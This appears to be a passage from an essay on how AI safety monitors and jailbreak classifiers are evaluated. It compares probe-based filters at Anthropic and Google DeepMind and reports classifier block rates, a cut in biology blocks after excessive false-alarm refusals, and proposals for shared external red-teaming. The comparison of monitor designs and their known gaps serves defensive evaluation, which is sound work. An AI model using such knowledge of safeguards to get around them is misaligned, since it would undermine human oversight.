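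MIB could not score these descriptions, but an auditing test like AuditBench could. So a suitable public test existed for the tool, even though some of the main interpretability leaderboards would have excluded it.

### Comparing one company with another

When companies need methods that academic harnesses leave out, they evidently build them. This fits the idea that harnesses influence research most in universities, where a publishable comparison matters more. But companies also have live traffic, paid attackers and products to protect, and any of these could explain the difference. Academics haven't ignored system-level defenses either, since PandaGuard includes 12 of them. The companies' systems also rely on linear probes, which are among the easiest methods to fit into a harness, so harnesses sometimes favor methods that work in practice.

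Without a shared test, it is hard to tell whose version is better. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* compares Anthropic's classifiers with the Gemini probes from Google DeepMind. Both systems first run a probe that uses little compute, then send doubtful cases to a language model. But Anthropic's probe reads every layer and judges the prompt together with the answer, while Google DeepMind's reads one middle layer and judges only the prompt. The two systems also target different risks. Nobody can work out from the published figures which design would stop more attacks on the same model.

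The deployed versions also keep changing. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a new classifier blocked one jailbreak technique, the one that had prompted US export controls, more than 99 percent of the time. A month later, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent because too many were false alarms. That must have helped biologists, but the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through.

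Outsiders do see some of this work. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code along with trained tools for open models. Even so, the UK's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

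Companies have reason to keep their filters secret, since attackers could practice on a public copy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them the same access as its own risk assessors. If other companies admitted the same evaluators, the evaluators could run one set of attacks against every company's defenses and publish the results without publishing the defenses.
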